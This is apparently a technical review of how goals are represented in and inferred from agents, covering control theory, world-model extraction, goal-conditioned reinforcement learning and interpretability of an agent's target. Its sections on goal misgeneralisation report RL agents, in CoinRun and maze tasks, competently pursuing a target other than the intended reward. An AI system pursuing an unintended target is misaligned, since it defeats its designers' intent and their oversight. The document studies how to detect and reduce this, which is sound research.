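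Editing one weight only partly changes the target. Suppose we change the first unit's weight on sₓ from −1 to 0. If no coordinate is negative, every column from the left edge to the star's column then gets the same score. The mouse will still go to the star's row, but it may stop anywhere from the left edge to the star. To send it to the gem instead, we can either exchange the star's and the gem's weights in all four units or keep the weights and swap the two objects' coordinates in the input to V. Neither change affects the world model's predictions.

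An overseer who had isolated V could search for the inputs that score highest, and would find that the mouse and the star are in the same place in all of them. Colognese expects the hardest part to be finding such a function inside a network and recognising that its output is a score.

Even then, the agent may not reach the highest-scoring state. If the star is at d2 in the walled grid and the planner looks only two moves ahead, the mouse goes to b2, which scores −2. No state within two moves of b2 scores higher, so a planner that prefers shorter plans will leave the mouse there permanently. If the planner looks three moves ahead, it finds a way around the wall.

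### The good regulator theorem

An agent also needs information about the world to use its target. Suppose the predictive controller, with no penalty on energy use, has a model that assumes the outdoor temperature is 20 when it is actually 10. Its cost function still contains the right target, but the room settles at 19. The feedback controller with a running total doesn't need to be given the outdoor temperature, but its total ends up equal to the heat the room loses, which seems to be information about the room.

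Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem of 1970 is the best-known attempt to show that every successful controller needs such knowledge. Their regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. They call the regulator good if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome, meaning that the outcome varies as little as possible. This standard doesn't include a target, so a regulator that always produced 40 degrees would be as good as one that always produced 20.

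Suppose that either a radiator or an electric fire would bring a cold room to exactly 20 degrees. A regulator that tosses a coin to choose between them does as well as any other. Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem doesn't cover this regulator, because *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out that the theorem applies only to good regulators that are not unnecessarily complex, despite its slogan about every good regulator. Without the needless complexity, a regulator always does the same thing in the same state, so its action is a function of the system's state. Conant and Ashby count this function as a model of the system, and they concluded that engineers should always begin by building a model. Richens and colleagues object that the function may be constant, which means that the regulator does the same thing in every state.

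Virgo and colleagues prove a replacement theorem that covers every good regulator. An observer first chooses which joint states of the agent and environment count as good. The agent is a good regulator if some of these states form a group that the pair never leaves once inside. For each internal state of the agent, the observer can list the environment states that occur with it in the group and treat that list as the agent's belief about its environment. Virgo and colleagues show that these beliefs always update consistently as the agent acts and receives new sensor readings.

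Because the theorem is so general, the model may be trivial. A doorstop is a good regulator of a door, but it has only one internal state, so the observer has to give it a single belief that never changes, roughly that the door is in one of the good states and will stay in them. The theorem also covers a detective who rules out suspects one by one and whose beliefs change with the evidence. Since it covers both cases, it gives engineers no reason to start with a model. The beliefs and the target are also partly the observer's choice, since another observer could choose a different set of good states.

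### The internal model principle

The *internal model principle* of control theory is more specific about what a controller must contain. It comes from a series of papers on linear systems, including *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators* (Francis and Wonham, 1975) and *The internal model principle of control theory* (Wonham and Francis, 1976). Francis and Wonham proved that a regulator needs feedback of the quantity it regulates if it is to keep working when the system's parameters change slightly. It also needs a model, inside the feedback loop, of the process that generates the set point and the disturbances.

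*The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) states the principle for systems in general. A controller driven only by the error receives no new input from outside while the error is zero, so its next state depends only on its present state. But its output must keep matching signals that may still be changing, so its own dynamics must reproduce the process that generates those signals.

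Wonham's familiar example is the integral term, which is a running total of the error. When the error is zero, the total repeats its last value, as does a process that generates a constant signal. This model is enough for a constant set point but not for a moving one. If the set point in the example room rises by half a degree a minute, the room will always be half a degree behind, because the total grows only while there is an error. A suitably tuned second total, which adds up the values of the first, would remove the lag, because it can keep growing after the error reaches zero.

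The internal model principle needs its extra conditions. Sontag, in *Adaptation Implies Internal Model*, points out that a system whose output is zero whatever the input regulates perfectly but contains no model. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, find some of the principle's assumptions very strong. One is that the controller stops responding to its surroundings once it reaches the target. A controller that keeps a draughty room between 19 and 21 degrees breaks this assumption because it must keep reacting to the draughts. Another is that each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system, which Baltieri and colleagues find hard to justify in practice. Without this assumption, they can show only that the controller models the whole system, including itself, rather than the environment alone.

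### Extracting a world model from choices

Neither result shows that an agent must be able to predict the effects of its actions. Richens and colleagues prove this for agents that can pursue many goals. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its rules never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. They also assume that the agent sees the full state and that its policy always gives the same action in the same circumstances.

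Each goal consists of conditions that must hold now, at the next step or eventually. The conditions can form a sequence, and the agent may have a choice between several sequences. A goal's *depth* is the number of conditions in its longest sequence. An agent with a failure rate, or *regret*, of δ has at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance of achieving any goal up to depth n.

For example, suppose a robot's push opens a stuck door 30% of the time. Researchers who can't look inside the robot want to find this probability. They give it an either-or goal. It can press a blue button and then have the door open on at most k of ten pushes, or press a red button and then have it open on more than k. There is no time limit, and the robot can always return to the door, so its chances depend only on how often a push works:

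| k | Chance of success after blue | Chance of success after red |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% |
| 2 | 38% | 62% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 4 | 85% | 15% |

The best possible agent presses red when k is 2 or less and blue when k is 3 or more, because 3 is the median number of openings in ten pushes. Richens and colleagues subtract a half from this switching point and divide by the number of pushes, which gives 2.5/10 = 0.25. With a hundred pushes, the agent switches at 30 and the estimate is 0.295. They need only the first button press for each k, so the robot never has to finish any of the tasks. They can recover the whole world model by repeating the procedure for every state, action and result.

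A worse agent gives a less precise estimate. With δ = 0.5, the robot may choose the worse button whenever that button's chance of success is at least half that of the better one. The robot could then switch at 2, 3 or 4, which gives an estimate anywhere from 0.15 to 0.35.

Ten pushes make a goal of depth 21, because each push adds two conditions and the button adds one. For a true probability of 0.3, the theorem's bounds on the error are:

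| Goal depth n | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.145 | 0.205 | 0.458 |
| 201 | 0.046 | 0.065 | 0.145 |
| 2,001 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.046 |

Greater depth makes up for greater regret. An agent guaranteed only a tenth of the best possible success rate must encode as accurate a model as a perfect agent if its guarantee covers goals about ten times as deep. The bound on the model's error is loose for rare events, however. If a push opened the door once in a thousand tries, the bound for a perfect agent at depth 201 would be 0.003, three times the probability itself. An agent can therefore do well without learning about unlikely results.

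### What the experiment tested

In their random environment, Richens and colleagues tested a simpler procedure, which compares a run of successes with a run of failures. A perfect robot would choose to try for three failures in a row (34%) over one opening (30%), and one opening over four failures in a row (24%). From these two choices, we can infer that the probability of an opening is between 0.28 and 0.32.

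Richens and colleagues trained ten agents on each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 random steps in the environment. For agents with 500 steps, the average error in the extracted probabilities fell only from 0.171 to 0.155 as the depth of the goals rose from 10 to 600. For agents with 10,000 steps, it fell from 0.066 to 0.031, with no further improvement after a depth of 200. Deeper goals probably stopped helping because the agents' knowledge was inaccurate.

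These agents had explicit world models, which they had learned from their random steps and used for planning. The extraction procedure used only their choices, so the experiment is good evidence that the procedure can recover a model from behaviour. The experiment does not show that agents built without a world model acquire one. Only the proof supports that claim, and it applies only to agents that meet its assumptions.

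### Agents that need no world model

The theorem does not apply to agents that care only about the next step. Suppose an agent that wants a door to open at once always pushes it instead of pulling it. Pushing might work 90% of the time and pulling 10%, but pushing would be just as good a choice if both worked 50% of the time, or if both worked 1% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove this exception with a similar argument.

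The theorem also doesn't apply to an agent with a single fixed target, such as a thermostat, because the procedure works by changing the goal. But the agent doesn't have to be good at every goal, because for each probability the proof uses only a small set of either-or goals, one for each value of k.

### Agents that act at random or see only part of the world

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* extends the result to partly random agents, but requires δ to be below one half. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between the blue and red buttons would reveal nothing about the door through its choices, yet it would always have at least half of the best possible chance of success. When δ is below one half, the error still shrinks as 1/√n. For agents that don't act at random, the paper also proves that comparing runs of successes and failures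 is enough, and the error shrinks faster, as (log n)/n.

The extension to agents that see only part of the environment is odder, because it holds even for an agent to which every state looks the same. Such an agent can move at random until it happens to have pushed the door ten times. It needs to know how often a push works only to choose the right button at the start, and it may achieve the goal without finding out that it has. The result depends on stating goals in terms of the real state of the world. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, an agent that sees nothing could be perfect without knowing anything about its environment. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false, since moving at random would no longer be the best strategy. The time penalty could matter more, because most practical agents have limited time.

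### Goal, model and policy

Planning works out the policy, inverse reinforcement learning the goal, and the extraction procedure the world model, in each case from the other two.

The predictive controller shows all three in one equation. Let G be the temperature in its cost function and O the outdoor temperature in its model. With no price on energy, the heat it adds is

u = G − 0.1 × O − 0.9 × T.

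Someone who knows G and O can calculate the policy. Suppose instead that an observer knows everything about the controller except G and O, and sees that it always adds 18 − 0.9T. The observer can conclude only that G = 18 + 0.1 × O, and needs to know one of the two values to work out the other. For example, if O is 10, then G must be 19, and if G is 20, then O must be 20. A controller with the right model and a target of 19 therefore adds the same heat at every temperature as one with a target of 20 and a model in which the outdoor temperature is 10 degrees too high.

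## Specifying the target for a reinforcement learning agent

A reinforcement learning agent learns its action rule rather than having it written by hand, so the agent has to acquire its target through training. A designer can train the agent on one reward, which stores the target in the weights, or train it on many goals and give the network the current one as an input.

Suppose an agent can step left or right in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. If only cell 4 gives a reward, the agent learns to step right from cells 1, 2 and 3 and left from cell 5. Its input doesn't include the target, so sending it to cell 2 requires more training. The designer also can't look up the agent's target to check that it is the intended one, and agents sometimes learn a different one.

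A goal-conditioned policy takes a goal g along with the state s, so changing g changes its target. But some of the target information is still in the weights, which determine that an input of 4 means the fourth cell from the left rather than the fourth from the right.

### Values for many goals

*Learning to Achieve Goals* (Kaelbling, 1993) presented DG-learning, an algorithm for agents whose goals keep changing. It did better than ordinary Q-learning in a fairly large simulated environment with random outcomes, and what the agent learned about one goal helped it with others.

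Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, trained neural networks to estimate the value of any state for any goal. Their method starts from a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal. If the agent loses a point for every step, the values in the corridor are these distances with a minus sign:

| Agent's cell | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Goal 4 | Goal 5 |
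|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Schaul and colleagues then look for a short vector for each state and each goal, such that the dot product of the two vectors (multiply the matching entries and add up the results) is close to the value in the table. Finally, they train one network to compute the state vectors from raw states and another to compute the goal vectors from raw goals. Such learned vectors are called *embeddings*. The networks can also embed goals that were missing from the table. After training with goals in only three rooms of a four-room maze, the agent could reach goals in the fourth room, whose cells it had encountered only as states.

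Short vectors were enough for near-perfect actions, but longer ones kept improving the values. The corridor shows how this can happen. Reproducing its table exactly takes vectors of five numbers, but two numbers can be enough to choose the right steps. Suppose each state has the vector (s², s) and each goal the vector (−1, 2g). For goal 4, the dot products are 7, 12, 15, 16 and 15. These are very different from the true values, but an agent that always steps to the neighbour with the higher number will still go the right way from every cell.

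### Hindsight relabelling

An agent that gets a distinctive reward only at its goal learns very little until it reaches the goal. In *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues got around this by treating wherever the agent ended up, after each attempt, as if it had been the goal.

Suppose the agent starts at cell 3 with cell 5 as its goal, and steps right, left and left. It ends at cell 2, having lost a point at every step. Relabelling stores the same three steps again with the goal changed to cell 2 and the rewards recalculated:

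| Step | Reward for goal 5 | Reward for goal 2 | Q-value for goal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 → 4 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 4 → 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 → 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the total reward for goal 2 if the agent takes that step and then makes the best use of what it has learned from these three steps. From cell 3, stepping left is worth 0 and stepping right is worth −2. So the agent failed to reach cell 5, but it learned how to reach cell 2 and that its first step would have been a detour on the way there.

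Relabelling works because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not what those actions do. Relabelling also needs a learning algorithm that can use actions chosen for another purpose. *GCHR* (2025) describes a more general version, where the new goal can be any state the agent reached later on the same trip. The first step above could then have cell 4, 3 or 2 as its goal.

One of the original tests used a row of switches, which the agent flipped one at a time to match a target pattern. A standard Q-learning network could solve this for up to 13 switches without relabelling and up to 50 with it. The researchers also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck, and pick up a box and place it. Their basic algorithm learned none of these tasks on its own, but it learned all three almost perfectly with relabelling.

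The arm learned faster when its goals varied than when every episode had the same goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore recommend training on many goals even if only one matters. This is a practical reason to give an agent a goal input even if it will only ever have one target.

### What form the goal can take

With one feature for each cell of the corridor, cell 4 looks like this in five common forms:

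| Form | Cell 4 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Raw state | 4 | the environment |
| Temporal distances | (3, 2, 1, 0, 1) | steps to the goal from each cell |
| Contrastive embedding | a learned vector | a network that predicts which states come later |
| Successor-feature weights | (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) | a fit to examples of the reward |
| Language instruction | "stop one cell before the right-hand end" | a person |

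Using a raw state as the goal loses no information and doesn't require training a representation. But the raw state also includes irrelevant details, such as the lighting in a photograph of the goal, and the policy has to infer which route to take. Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a goal behind a wall. The difference between the goal's coordinates and the agent's points straight through the wall, but the agent may have to start by walking away from the goal.

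Temporal distances describe the goal by how long it takes to reach it, so they account for walls. The simplest way to learn them is to pick two states from the same trip and train a network to predict the number of steps between them. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) describes a version that uses trips imagined by a world model. Distances learned this way include the agent's detours. In the relabelled trip, the agent got from cell 3 to cell 2 once in three steps and once in one, so a network trained to minimize its squared error would predict a distance of 2, although the true distance is 1.

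For a contrastive embedding, Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, train one network to embed a state and action and another to embed a goal. They show the networks a state and action together with either a state from later on the same trip or a state picked at random, and the networks learn to tell these cases apart by the dot product of the embeddings. If training succeeds completely, the dot product is

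log [p(g|s,a) / p(g)],

where p(g|s,a) is the probability of being at g later on, with distant times counting for less, and p(g) is how common g is overall. To reach g, the policy picks the action with the highest dot product. The term p(g) makes no difference to this choice, because it is the same for every action.

These probabilities can mislead a new policy because they describe the agent that collected the data. Suppose a left turn at a junction can lead to the goal in 2 steps, but after turning left the recorded agent usually wandered off and reached the goal only a tenth of the time. After turning right, it always reached the goal in 6 steps. If each step of delay multiplies the score by 0.9, left gets 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.08 and right gets 0.9⁶ = 0.53, so the policy turns right. An agent that knew the way would get 0.9² = 0.81 by turning left. Eysenbach and colleagues let the new policy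 collect more data and then train again, which can correct such mistakes but isn't possible for an agent that has only old recordings.

*Successor features* can express goals that aren't a single state. In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the reward is a weighted sum of features of what happens, and the goal is the list of weights. The agent learns how much of each feature it can expect to collect after each action. The Q-value is the dot product of these amounts and the weights. For a new goal, the agent only needs new weights, which it can find by fitting them to examples of the reward. In the corridor, the weights (0, −5, 0, 1, 0) give the agent 1 point for each visit to cell 4 and take away 5 points for each visit to cell 2.

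The method fails when no weighting of the features can single out the goal. If the only features were "at cell 1" and "at cell 5", no weights could reward cell 3 more than cells 2 and 4. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) cites a guarantee of an optimal policy, but it applies only to rewards that are weighted sums of the features.

Forward-backward representations require no hand-designed features. The agent learns a forward embedding F of the state, action and task, and a backward embedding B of a later state, both from how often it visits each state. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) defines the goal vector for a new reward as the average of r(s)B(s) over states. If only one state gives a reward, the goal vector is a multiple of that state's B, which *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as a summary of the possible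 routes to that state. According to *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), this method can in theory represent any reward function. In practice, the vectors have a limited number of dimensions, so they only approximate the reward function.

An encoder has to turn a language instruction into a vector, and designers typically train the policy on demonstrations paired with written descriptions. An instruction specifies the target only as precisely as its words do. Every position in the drawer satisfies "Put the cube in the drawer", so that instruction works only if the exact position doesn't matter. The encoder can also fail by giving similar vectors to instructions that call for opposite actions, such as "left of the box" and "right of the box". Relabelling is also harder with language than with positions. Andrychowicz and colleagues assume that for any state it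 is easy to find a goal which that state satisfies. This is trivial for positions, but for language a person or another model has to describe what the robot has just done.

### Dual goal representations

Park, Mann and Levine, in *Dual Goal Representations*, define the representation of a goal as the full set of temporal distances to it, one from every state:

φ(g) = [d(s₁,g), d(s₂,g), …, d(s_K,g)].

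Each column of the corridor table is one of these representations. The column for the goal at cell 4 is (3, 2, 1, 0, 1), and the column for the goal at cell 2 is (1, 0, 1, 2, 3).

An agent at cell 3 is one step from either goal, so the third number is 1 in both lists. Like the distance code that Hyeon and colleagues analysed, this number alone gives the value of the agent's state but not the direction to step. The full list also contains the distances from the neighbouring cells. For the goal at cell 4, these are 2 on the left and 0 on the right, so the agent should step right. For the goal at cell 2, they are reversed, so it should step left.

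The *sufficiency theorem* generalises this. In any environment, some policy given only the state and φ(g) does as well as the best policy given the goal itself. In the proof, the policy looks up the distance d to the goal from each state that an action might lead to, then picks the action with the highest average γᵈ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and the goal at cell 4, stepping right from cell 3 scores 1 and stepping left scores 0.81.

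This policy needs information about where its actions lead, and φ(g) doesn't contain it. But a policy may not need every distance. In the corridor, a single distance would be enough if the agent always measured it from cell 1, because only cell 4 is at a distance of 3 from cell 1.

The formal definition of d takes the highest achievable average of γ^steps and converts it back into a number of steps. When outcomes are random, this isn't quite the average number of steps. If the best route takes 1 or 9 steps with equal probability and γ is 0.9, d is 4.2, while the average is 5.

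Under the *noise-invariance theorem*, irrelevant detail in a goal does not change its representation. Suppose the agent's goal is a photograph, and a lamp in the corridor flickers by itself. Photographs of cell 4 with the lamp on and off have the same representation, because each cell is as far from one as from the other. The theorem assumes that each photograph could have come from only one cell, and that reaching the right cell counts as success whatever the lamp is doing. The designer's definition of success therefore determines what counts as noise. If the designer wanted the agent to be at cell 4 while the lamp was on, this representation would omit part of the goal.

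### Training and results

In a large environment, nobody can list the distance to the goal from every state. Park, Mann and Levine train a value function of the form V(s,g) = ψ(s)·φ(g) on recorded trips and keep the goal embedding φ(g), usually 256 numbers. Their loss penalises underestimates more heavily than overestimates, so the values lean towards the best outcomes in the recordings rather than an average that includes detours. They then train a separate policy that receives φ(g) in place of the goal.

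The value function could rank actions without the separate policy. Using it this way raised success from 28% to 58% in one maze but did worse on the five other tasks tested. A dot product is apparently enough to learn what matters about a goal but often too simple to control a robot's joints.

They tested the method on 20 tasks from the collection that Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) published in *OGBench*. On the 13 tasks where the agent receives numbers instead of images, they combined it with three learning algorithms. GCIVL learns values and imitates the recorded actions that turned out better than expected, CRL is the contrastive method, and GCFBC only imitates. Average success with the raw goal and with the dual representation was:

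| Algorithm | Seven mazes, raw | Seven mazes, dual | Five robot-arm tasks, raw | Five robot-arm tasks, dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCIVL | 35% | 37% | 30% | 50% |
| CRL | 49% | 50% | 11% | 27% |
| GCFBC | 29% | 33% | 8% | 11% |

With GCIVL and CRL, nearly all the improvement came from the robot arm tasks. On the remaining task, in which a four-legged robot dribbles a ball, the score with GCIVL fell from 47% to 31%. Over all 13 tasks, the dual representation averaged 41% with GCIVL, compared with 34% for the raw goal and 15% for a contrastive embedding. With GCFBC, the dual representation and the contrastive embedding both averaged 23%.

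On the seven tasks with images, the dual representation was best or joint best on five. It scored zero on the other two, both puzzles, where the raw goal reached 22% and 65%. Those two failures brought its average over the seven tasks down to 30%, compared with 38% for the raw goal. The researchers trace the failures to how the network combines its inputs. A policy with the raw goal can stack the current and goal images and compare them pixel by pixel, while one with an embedding receives the goal only after a separate network has compressed it. When they made the raw-goal policy process its images separately, it also fell to zero on both puzzles.

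Another experiment used exact distances on Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a button switches the colour of that button and its neighbours. The goal was represented as a list of its distances from 64 random boards. Agents learned much faster with this list than with the raw board, even though both identify the goal uniquely, so the improvement can't have come from extra information about the goal. But the agents also received their current board in the same form, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

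### Exact distances in mazes

*Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues, September 2026) isolated the effect of the goal representation by replacing the learned one with a perfect one and changing nothing else. The perfect representation used the exact number of steps between any two cells of a maze, found by search. Over five mazes with GCIVL, the average success rate was 48% with exact distances and 51% with learned ones. In nine comparisons across two algorithms, there was no clear difference in six, exact distances did better in two, and learned distances did better in one.

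They then corrupted the exact distances on antmaze-large, a large maze for a four-legged robot. In the worst version, goals in the furthest quarter of the maze came out in roughly reverse order of distance. Success fell by 6 points with GCIVL and 5 with CRL, which was within the variation between training runs. Even a random code for each goal cell, with no information about distance at all, did as well as the real distances. Changing how the agent's own position entered the network made much more difference:

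| Input to GCIVL on antmaze-large | Success |
|---|---|
| Raw goal | 16% |
| Learned goal distances | 32% |
| Exact goal distances | 30% |
| Random code for the goal's cell | 32% |
| Random code for the agent's own cell | 72% |
| Raw goal and position features | 71% |
| Learned goal distances and position features | 84% |

The position features are sines and cosines of 128 random combinations of the agent's two coordinates. Unlike the codes for cells, they don't require a map of the maze. Sakib and colleagues think the features help by making different positions easier for the network to tell apart. The robot's observation has 29 numbers, mostly about its joints, and only two of them give its position. Rescaling those two numbers to match the others lowered success to 7%. The features didn't help in mazes where the agent is a simple point, whose observation has only four numbers. Why the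 network needs this help is still an open question.

The goal representation made some difference. The learned one added 13 points on top of the position features, and any code for the goal's cell, even a random one, did better than raw coordinates. These agents seem to have used the codes mainly to identify the goal.

Exact distances may still help if the network's design lets it use them. The standard design joins the goal representation to the state. Sakib and colleagues also tried *cross-attention*, in which the current state determines which distances the network attends to. With this design in both the policy and the value function, success rose from 30% to 63% for exact distances, but only from 32% to 36% for learned distances. When they checked which distances the network used, they found that it attended to places near the goal rather than working out the shortest route.

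### Why robot arms may be different

Sakib and colleagues ran their goal-corruption tests only in mazes, where a search can compute the exact distances. They also tried cross-attention on two robot-arm tasks, and it was slightly worse than the standard design on one and no better on the other. No single pair of coordinates locates the agent in a robot-arm task, so it isn't clear what the position features would encode.

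The maze also has far fewer possible goals than a cube task. The version of antmaze-large that they searched has 736 cells, and a network can learn what to do for each one separately. If three cubes could each be in any of 736 places, there would be about 400 million arrangements, and almost every goal would be new to the agent. A random code would then be useless, because it would not reflect how a new goal resembles familiar ones. This explanation is a guess, but it fits two results. Dual representations helped much more on robot-arm tasks than in mazes, and Hyeon and colleagues improved performance on cube tasks by changing only the goal representation.

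Swaminathan and colleagues found more evidence by replacing the raw goal of a contrastive agent that learns by practising. They gave it the direction and distance from the current position to the goal instead, measured between learned embeddings. In pushing tasks, the position is the object's, so the direction describes how the object should move. Success rose from 4% to 74% on the easiest of three pushing tasks, and from 29% to 69% and 13% to 54% on the harder two. A larger network with the raw goal reached only 5% on the easiest task, so the extra inputs hadn't helped just by making the network bigger. In a separate puck-pushing test, they reversed the direction given to a trained agent, and its success rate fell from 36% to 3%.

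The direction depends on the object's present position as well as the goal, so the improvement can't be attributed to the goal information alone. The improvement also didn't extend to every task that involves moving objects. When a four-legged robot had to push a block out of its way to reach the goal, success fell from 46% to 20%, though the results varied widely between training runs.

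## Narrowing down an agent's target from its behaviour

An agent that always found cheese in the top right corner of its training mazes may have learned to go to the cheese or to the corner. Researchers who want to find the target inside the network need a list of such candidates before they start, because they can check whether some activations vary with the position of the cheese only if they have thought of the cheese. Observing the agent's behaviour is an easy way to shorten the list.

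### Situations in which the candidates disagree

The training reward is an obvious candidate for the agent's target. Others are things that accompanied the reward during training, such as a place, a colour, a direction of movement or a step on the way. Researchers can work out the best action for each candidate in many situations and keep the situations where those actions differ. If the cheese is in the top right corner of a maze, the best turn at every junction is the same whether the target is the cheese or that corner, but if the cheese is at the bottom left, the best turns differ at many junctions.

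Suppose an agent's target is either the cheese or the corner, every junction has two exits, and the agent takes the exit towards its target 90% of the time. Where the same exit leads towards both, the agent's choice is equally probable whichever is the target, so even a thousand such junctions leave the odds unchanged. Where the exits differ, a turn towards the cheese has a probability of 0.9 if the target is the cheese and 0.1 if it is the corner, which multiplies the odds in favour of the cheese by 9. Five such turns multiply them by 9⁵, or 59,049. A researcher who had thought the corner 1,000 times as likely would now favour the cheese by about 59 to 1.

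Even an agent whose target is the cheese will make all five turns correctly only 59% of the time. If it makes one mistake, the five turns together multiply the odds by 9³, or 729. If the agent is less reliable and follows its target at only 60% of junctions, each correct turn multiplies the odds by just 1.5, and it takes 28 correct turns in a row to pass a factor of 59,049.

The calculation compares only the two candidates the researcher thought of. If the cheese was on the left at all five junctions, an agent that always turns left would produce the same odds in favour of the cheese. The junctions should therefore come from different mazes, with the cheese on different sides.

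### Goal misgeneralisation

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experiments in which agents kept their abilities in a new situation but pursued the wrong target. The agents learned to play simple video games from pixels, on randomly generated levels.

In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of the level and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding enemies and obstacles as competently as before.

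The agent still picked up many coins by accident. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. Collecting the coin is therefore very weak evidence that the agent was aiming for it. A coin placed well away from the path to the exit makes a better test.

Running to the end of the level is also consistent with two possible targets, "move right" and "go to the wall where the coin used to be". These lead to different actions only at the wall, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

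The agents had a second network, called a *critic*, which estimates the value of each state and helps to train the policy. The critic gave the highest values to states just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to those values. Someone who inferred the agent's target from its critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall. Like the heuristic in A* search, the critic contained information about a target that differed from where the agent went.

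The researchers also tested agents in mazes:

| Training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese in a random place | The agent went to the corner |
| Reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line | A red diagonal line and a yellow gem | The agent chose the gem 89% of the time (102 trials) |
| Reward for opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | The agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

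The 89% excludes trials in which the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) repeated the test in a simpler five-by-five maze with no dead ends, to remove other differences between the two objects. In a maze that small, even an agent moving at random usually reaches one of the objects in time, so the paper reports each agent's capability as well as its preference.

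In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere. The maze agent needed more variety in training. It continued to rely on location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region around the corner, and a later maze network pursued both the cheese and the corner.

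Adding variety works because training then includes situations where the candidate targets lead to different actions. Designers can add these situations by hand only for candidates they have thought of. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explores a more automatic approach, training the agent to minimise its largest shortfall from the best possible reward across all levels.

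### Outcome devaluation

An agent may reliably produce an outcome without taking account of the outcome's current value. Psychologists call such behaviour a *habit* and use a test called *outcome devaluation* to distinguish it from *goal-directed action*.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food. The rats also received a second kind, which did not depend on the lever. The researchers then gave half of the rats an aversion to the lever's food and the other half an aversion to the second food. Experimenters usually create an aversion by pairing the food with an injection that makes the animal sick, as Bouton (2021) describes in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*. When the rats could press the lever again, but no food came out, those with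 an aversion to the lever's food pressed less than the others.

Both groups had acquired an aversion, and a follow-up test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so aversion alone can't explain the difference. Pressing the lever produced nothing during the test, so the rats couldn't have learned then that it now produced something disgusting. They must have used their knowledge of which food the lever had produced, together with how much they now wanted that food.

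A rat pressing a lever out of habit would keep pressing even if it would refuse the food when offered. According to Bouton, about 360 rewarded presses can create a habit when the lever works throughout a long session. But when the lever worked only during 30-second tones, pressing was still goal-directed after about 1,054 rewarded presses. In another experiment with such tones, a habit formed if the rats could earn food in every tone, but not if they could earn it in only half of them. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing once the reward becomes predictable.

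If the devaluation fails, goal-directed action can look like habit. Another way to devalue a food is to let the subject fill up on it, as in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*. In human studies using this method, many people kept working for the food after only one day of training, which some researchers took as evidence that habits had formed quickly. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that these people still wanted the food, perhaps to eat later. They ran a similar experiment with 107 participants in which one outcome began to cost money. Habit-like responses became much rarer, and they were more common among participants for whom the devaluation had worked less well. Extra training made no difference. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) similarly remark, in *The degraded contingency test fails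 to detect habit induction in humans*, that the shift to habit seen in animals has been hard to reproduce in people.

Researchers can apply the same test to a goal-conditioned policy by changing its goal. But a maze network trained on one reward has no input for the cheese's value, so it would go to the cheese even if cheese had become harmful. This is a habit by the standard used for rats, although the network can find the cheese in mazes it has never seen. An agent can therefore fail the test and still have information about its target.

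### How well a target predicts behaviour

Researchers may also want to know whether an agent is pursuing any target at all. Langosco and colleagues compared how probable an agent's path was if it came from a goal-seeking agent, with every accessible square as a possible goal, or from a "device", which has an action for each state. In a small grid world, a policy that went to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of being an agent, compared with 7% for a policy that had memorised one path and acted at random elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

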